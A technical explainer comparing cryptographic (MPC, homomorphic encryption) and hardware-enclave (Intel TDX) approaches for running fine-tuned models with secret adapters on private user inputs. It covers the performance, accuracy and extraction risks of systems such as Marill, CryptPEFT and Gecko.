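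If the delta sits in a TEE on the user's own device, the input can stay on the device, which solves most of the problem. On a server, the two main solutions are cryptography and TEEs. Cryptography lets the two parties compute on numbers that neither can read in full. With a TEE, both parties give their secrets to a program that they have checked and that the server's operator can't spy on.

### Computing on hidden numbers

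Secure multi-party computation (MPC) commonly splits each secret number into random shares. Suppose arithmetic again wraps around at 101 and the user's number is 7. The user keeps 58 and gives the owner 50, which add up to 108 and wrap around to 7. As with a masked value in TEESlice, either share alone reveals nothing about the secret number. To multiply the hidden 7 by a public weight of 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3, without exchanging any messages. The results wrap around to 73 and 49, which add up to 122 and wrap around to 21.

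Multiplying by a secret weight w is harder. The parties need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They reveal the differences ε = x − a and δ = w − b, which look random, and then compute shares of

xw = c + εb + δa + εδ.

With x = 7, w = 5, a = 2 and b = 3, the differences are 5 and 2, and the formula gives 6 + 15 + 4 + 10 = 35.

Non-linear steps take even more time and traffic, because comparing two hidden numbers requires working on their individual bits over many rounds of messages. In the most efficient setups that Rathee and colleagues analysed, operations other than plain arithmetic took over 88% of the time and traffic for 2,048 tokens. The best existing system needed 23 seconds and 15.9 gigabytes of traffic to produce one token from a model with 137 million weights. The researchers expected a model with 7 billion weights to need about 6.5 minutes and 240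 gigabytes.

### Why ordinary LoRA is a poor fit

A public backbone should help a lot, since the user can download it and run it on their own input without encryption. If the secret weights were used only at the end, the two parties would need MPC only for that step.

LoRA usually puts secret weights throughout the network, including the first layer, so that layer's output depends on both the user's input and the owner's adapter. A user who saw this output could subtract the public part and solve for the adapter, as an attacker at the edge of a TEE can. An owner who saw it would learn about the input. The output and everything computed from it therefore have to stay hidden from both. As Rathee and colleagues point out, a single private weight forces all later non-linear steps into MPC, even those in public layers.

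In *CRYPTPEFT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a vision transformer with LoRA adapters under MPC, over a simulated connection of 400 megabits a second with a delay of 4 milliseconds. Classifying one picture took about 546 seconds.

### Secret weights only in the last layers

Rathee and colleagues' system, Marill, freezes the backbone's early layers and fine-tunes only the later ones. The user runs the frozen layers locally, then starts MPC with the server. Freezing half of a 26-layer language model roughly halved the MPC overhead.

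Marill also uses LoRA to reduce computation inside the private layers. Merging a finished adapter into the backbone would make every number in the merged matrix secret. If the developers keep the adapter separate, the computation needs messages only for multiplying by the adapter's two thin matrices, not for multiplying by the public matrix. For a 3,200 by 3,200 matrix and an adapter of rank 64, this reduces the multiplications that need messages from 10.24 million to 409,600 per token, a factor of 25.

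Each attention head compares tokens in its own way. Under MPC, the overhead of attention's non-linear steps grows with the number of heads but not with their width, so Marill also merges similar heads into fewer, wider ones. This keeps all the pretrained weights.

Together, these changes made Marill 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than a fully fine-tuned model under the same MPC protocols and cut traffic by a factor of 2.4 to 6.9. Marill typically kept over 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. On a programming test, for example, the fully tuned model scored 61%. Freezing half the layers lowered the score to 56.7%, and merging heads as well lowered it to 55.5%.

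The fastest setup isn't necessarily the most accurate. When two parties processed a prompt without a helper, LoRA gave the largest speed-up of any single change, 4.9 times. The 11.3-times speed-up therefore almost certainly comes from combining LoRA with freezing, which sometimes hurt performance badly on the chat and programming tests. The two-party experiments also used only 64 tokens of text and a very fast local network. Even if the full speed-up carried over to the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier estimate, that model would still take about 35 seconds to produce its first token.

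### Letting data flow one way

Marill's secret results still pass through the backbone's last layers. CryptPEFT, by Xia and colleagues, prevents this by letting data flow only from the backbone to the adapters, so the user can run the entire public backbone locally. The user encrypts the intermediate results that the adapters need and sends them to the server. The two parties then run the adapters and the final classifier under MPC, and only the user sees the answer.

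Ordinary adapters lose accuracy under this rule. The table compares LoRA, with and without the rule, to the version of CryptPEFT tuned for speed, on the same simulated connection.

| Task | LoRA, ordinary | LoRA, one-way | CryptPEFT | CryptPEFT's time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad categories) | 97.31% | 95.84% | 97.23% | 2.45 s |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories) | 87.41% | 83.73% | 85.47% | 2.26 s |
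| Food-101 (dishes) | 83.95% | 80.13% | 84.38% | 1.85 s |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.81% | 63.17% | 90.27% | 2.78 s |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 84.37% | 80.76% | 91.45% | 1.61 s |

Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to the way a vision transformer gathers information. It represents each patch of the picture as a token and adds a summary token, which the classifier reads. With ordinary LoRA, the backbone's later attention layers carry the information an adapter extracts from a patch to the summary token. The one-way rule prevents this. The loss was largest on house numbers, which look least like the pictures the backbone was trained on.

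CryptPEFT therefore gives the adapter an attention step of its own:

L(QKᵀ)V

Here Q, K and V are tables computed from the tokens, and QKᵀ measures how relevant each token is to every other token. Standard attention applies softmax, a non-linear function, to QKᵀ. CryptPEFT replaces softmax with a learned linear map, L, which needs only addition and multiplication. An automatic search then chooses the number of heads, the rank and the number of adapters, using a model of the overhead each choice adds under MPC.

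Under MPC, LoRA took about nine minutes to classify a picture, so few people would deploy it. CryptPEFT was about 250 times faster. A more useful comparison is with retraining only the backbone's last layer, which also lets the user run the earlier layers locally. This method took about 45 seconds per picture. CryptPEFT was 20.6 times faster than that on average and 0.83 percentage points more accurate.

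CryptPEFT's automatic search may leak a little information about the private data that guide it, because the resulting architecture depends on those data. Rathee and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier systems. The search produced an architecture with one attention head for CIFAR-100 and one with twelve for house numbers. Encryption doesn't hide the architecture, because both parties need to know it to run the protocol. The leak is probably small compared with what the answers reveal.

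### Encrypting the features of a public encoder

Gecko, the system of Wei and colleagues, also sends data one way but uses homomorphic encryption instead of MPC. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. For example, it can combine an encrypted 7 and an encrypted 5 into an encrypted 12. Gecko classifies a picture as follows:

1. The user runs a frozen public network and collects the outputs of many of its layers, 52 in the main version.
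2. A fixed public formula compresses each layer's output to 2,000 numbers, which makes 104,000 in total.
3. The user encrypts these numbers and sends them to the server.
4. The server applies its private predictor to the encrypted numbers and returns one encrypted score per category. It first subtracts the average score from each, so that the scores reveal only what the user needs to calculate probabilities.
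5. The user decrypts the scores and converts them to probabilities.

Gecko needs only one exchange of messages. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.99 seconds in total and sent 10.8 megabytes. Two earlier systems that protected a complete network of similar size took 145 and 188 seconds and sent more than a gigabyte. On six kinds of medical images, Gecko took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds with a smaller backbone, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary model's. The ordinary model was only a new classifier on the backbone's final features, so the comparison doesn't show how Gecko would do against LoRA or full fine-tuning.

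Much of the time and traffic Gecko requires is for security. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly improved beyond about 20,000 numbers, but Wei and colleagues use 104,000 to make the predictor harder to copy. Going from 2,000 to 104,000 raised the time from about 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and the traffic from 1.3 to 10.8 megabytes.

### Decrypting after every adapter

These one-way systems handle classifiers. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) applied homomorphic encryption to a language model, ChatGLM2-6B, and kept LoRA's usual two-way flow. The user runs the public model locally. At each adapter, the user encrypts the input values and sends them to the server, which multiplies them by the secret matrices and returns the encrypted result. The user decrypts this result and continues running the model.

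The user does all the non-linear computation on ordinary numbers, so the scheme takes only 1.61 seconds per token, which is fast for cryptography. A 200-token reply would still take more than five minutes.

The drawback is that the user sees each adapter's inputs and outputs. Xia and colleagues call this arrangement insecure, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily calculate plain low-rank matrices from these. Zhang and colleagues replace each adapter with a Private Linear Layer, which they say computes the same function. They claim that extracting it is as hard as solving the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

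In LWE, an attacker tries to find a secret list s from many random lists a and the matching values of

a · s + e,

where e is a small random error and the arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number. Without the errors, this would be an ordinary set of linear equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient solution for suitable sizes.

A reduction to LWE can show that recovering certain hidden numbers is hard, but it can't hide what a layer does from someone who is free to use it. The user's model works only if each adapter returns approximately BAx. A user who chooses the inputs could therefore recover an approximate copy of BA column by column, as with the unmasked adapters in PKUS. The server can't block such inputs because it can't read them. Adding errors would help only if the attacker couldn't average them out or reduce their relative size by sending larger inputs, and large errors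 would also spoil an honest user's replies.

The claimed reduction also doesn't cover an attacker who trains a copy on the finished text. The user's input is better protected because its security depends on the encryption rather than the altered adapter.

### Two secrets in one trust domain

The service that Li and colleagues built with Intel's TDX takes the hardware route. TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain, from the cloud company that runs it. The adapter's owner and the client each release a secret to this machine, but only after checking it separately:

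1. The cloud company starts the trust domain from a fixed image.
2. The client and the owner each open their own encrypted connection, and each judges the attestation evidence by its own policy.
3. If satisfied, the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends its input.
4. The service decrypts the adapter, runs the entire model inside the trust domain and returns the answer over the client's connection.

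Each party checks the evidence independently and withholds its secret if it rejects that evidence. The owner's connection never carries the client's inputs or answers, and the client never receives the adapter.

The client also needs to know that the service uses the adapter, since the backbone alone is free. Li and colleagues compared 144 pairs of replies, with the adapter on and off, and the replies differed in every pair. In another test, they replaced a public model file after the program had checked it but before it loaded the model. All 180 outputs changed when the program reopened the file, but none changed when it used the checked copy in memory. With a read-only image, the two loading methods no longer differed, because nobody could replace the file.

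The main experiment extracted customers' requirements from 400 conversations about hotels and restaurants. The protected service produced exactly the same tokens as the same model running directly in the same trust domain, so wrapping the model in a service did not change its output. Both got the full list of requirements right 60% of the time. The adapter on an ordinary GPU did so 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Moving the model from a GPU to a TEE did change some replies, since the two matched word for word in only 310 of the 400 cases.

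The time ratio has the same limit. The service took 1.0094 times as long as the direct run, but both runs were inside TDX. The ratio therefore measures the time added by communication and scheduling, not the slowdown from TDX itself or from running without a GPU.

Several other conditions weaken the evidence:

- The platform's out-of-date security status, which only the looser policy accepted, means that it may have lacked fixes for known flaws.
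- The operators had not turned on Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software. The checks relied on the boot measurements instead.
- The threat model excludes side channels.
- The model had only 0.6 billion weights and ran on an ordinary processor, with one adapter and one request at a time.

According to Li and colleagues, OpenPCC (2026) protects prompts and replies on commercial TEEs but doesn't cover the case where an adapter owner releases a separate key. LoRATEE (2025) keeps private adapters in a TEE and sends masked values to a GPU, but its tests used only a simulated TEE.

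### Trust, cost and accuracy

The systems ran different models on different hardware, so their times don't form a ranking.

| System | What its security relies on | Reported time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marill | MPC, with an outside helper in the faster versions | 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than a fully tuned model under MPC | Typically over 90% of full fine-tuning's performance |
| CryptPEFT | MPC | 1.6 to 2.8 s per picture | Between 1.9 points below and 7.1 above ordinary LoRA |
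| Gecko | Homomorphic encryption | 0.4 to 2.2 s per input | Between 1.0 point below and 1.7 above a new classifier on the backbone's final features |
| The scheme of Zhang, Zheng and Bao | Homomorphic encryption for the input, the altered layer for the adapter | 1.61 s per token | Meant to match the original adapter |
| The TDX service | Intel's hardware and the approved software | About 1.4 s for a reply of 16 or 64 tokens | Same tokens as a direct run in TDX |

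For language models, the hardware approach is far more practical. The TDX service averaged about 0.036 seconds per token, roughly 45 times faster than the homomorphic scheme, although it ran a model a tenth the size. Once connected, it also sent about 1.4 kilobytes per request. For a small image classifier, one or two seconds of cryptography may be acceptable, especially for a hospital that doesn't want to trust a chip maker.

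Cryptography keeps each secret with its owner, while a TEE holds both the adapter and the input in readable form. A single flaw in the chip or the approved program could therefore expose both. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't prove that it is harmless, so both parties still have to inspect it or trust someone who has.

All three one-way or late-layer cryptographic designs assume that both parties follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. The user therefore has no proof that the server applied the advertised adapter, whereas the TDX service does provide that proof. MPC may also rely on a trusted outside dealer to supply the random a, b and c, and this dealer could help one party uncover the other's secrets. Rathee and colleagues class CrypTen, the software behind CryptPEFT, among the systems that rely on such a dealer.

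### Copying through legitimate answers

None of these systems stops a customer from training a copy on the answers it pays for. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude this attack, and Xia and colleagues regard whatever the answers reveal as unavoidable. Wei and colleagues aim only to avoid increasing the risk, and they copied Gecko fairly well with 6,400 queries in their test.

An attacker may also be able to calculate Gecko's predictor exactly. In Gecko's main version the predictor is linear, and the user knows all of its inputs and receives a score for every category. This is the same situation as a secret head on a frozen public encoder, so one more query than there are features should be enough. The chest X-ray model uses 88,000 features and answers in 0.43 seconds, so 88,001 queries would take about ten and a half hours. Wei and colleagues didn't test this attack, and it could fail if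 the features overlap too much or the encryption's rounding errors are too large. But the encryption itself wouldn't prevent it, because honest customers have to receive the same scores.

Hiding the input can make copying harder to detect. A provider that sees only encrypted numbers can't notice that a customer is sending unrelated pictures to a bird classifier, though it can still count and limit queries. In a TEE, the approved program reads the input and could screen it without showing it to the adapter's owner. The TDX service already limits the length of prompts and replies, and its designers could also add a query limit or a check for suspicious inputs there, as long as the client agrees to run that program.
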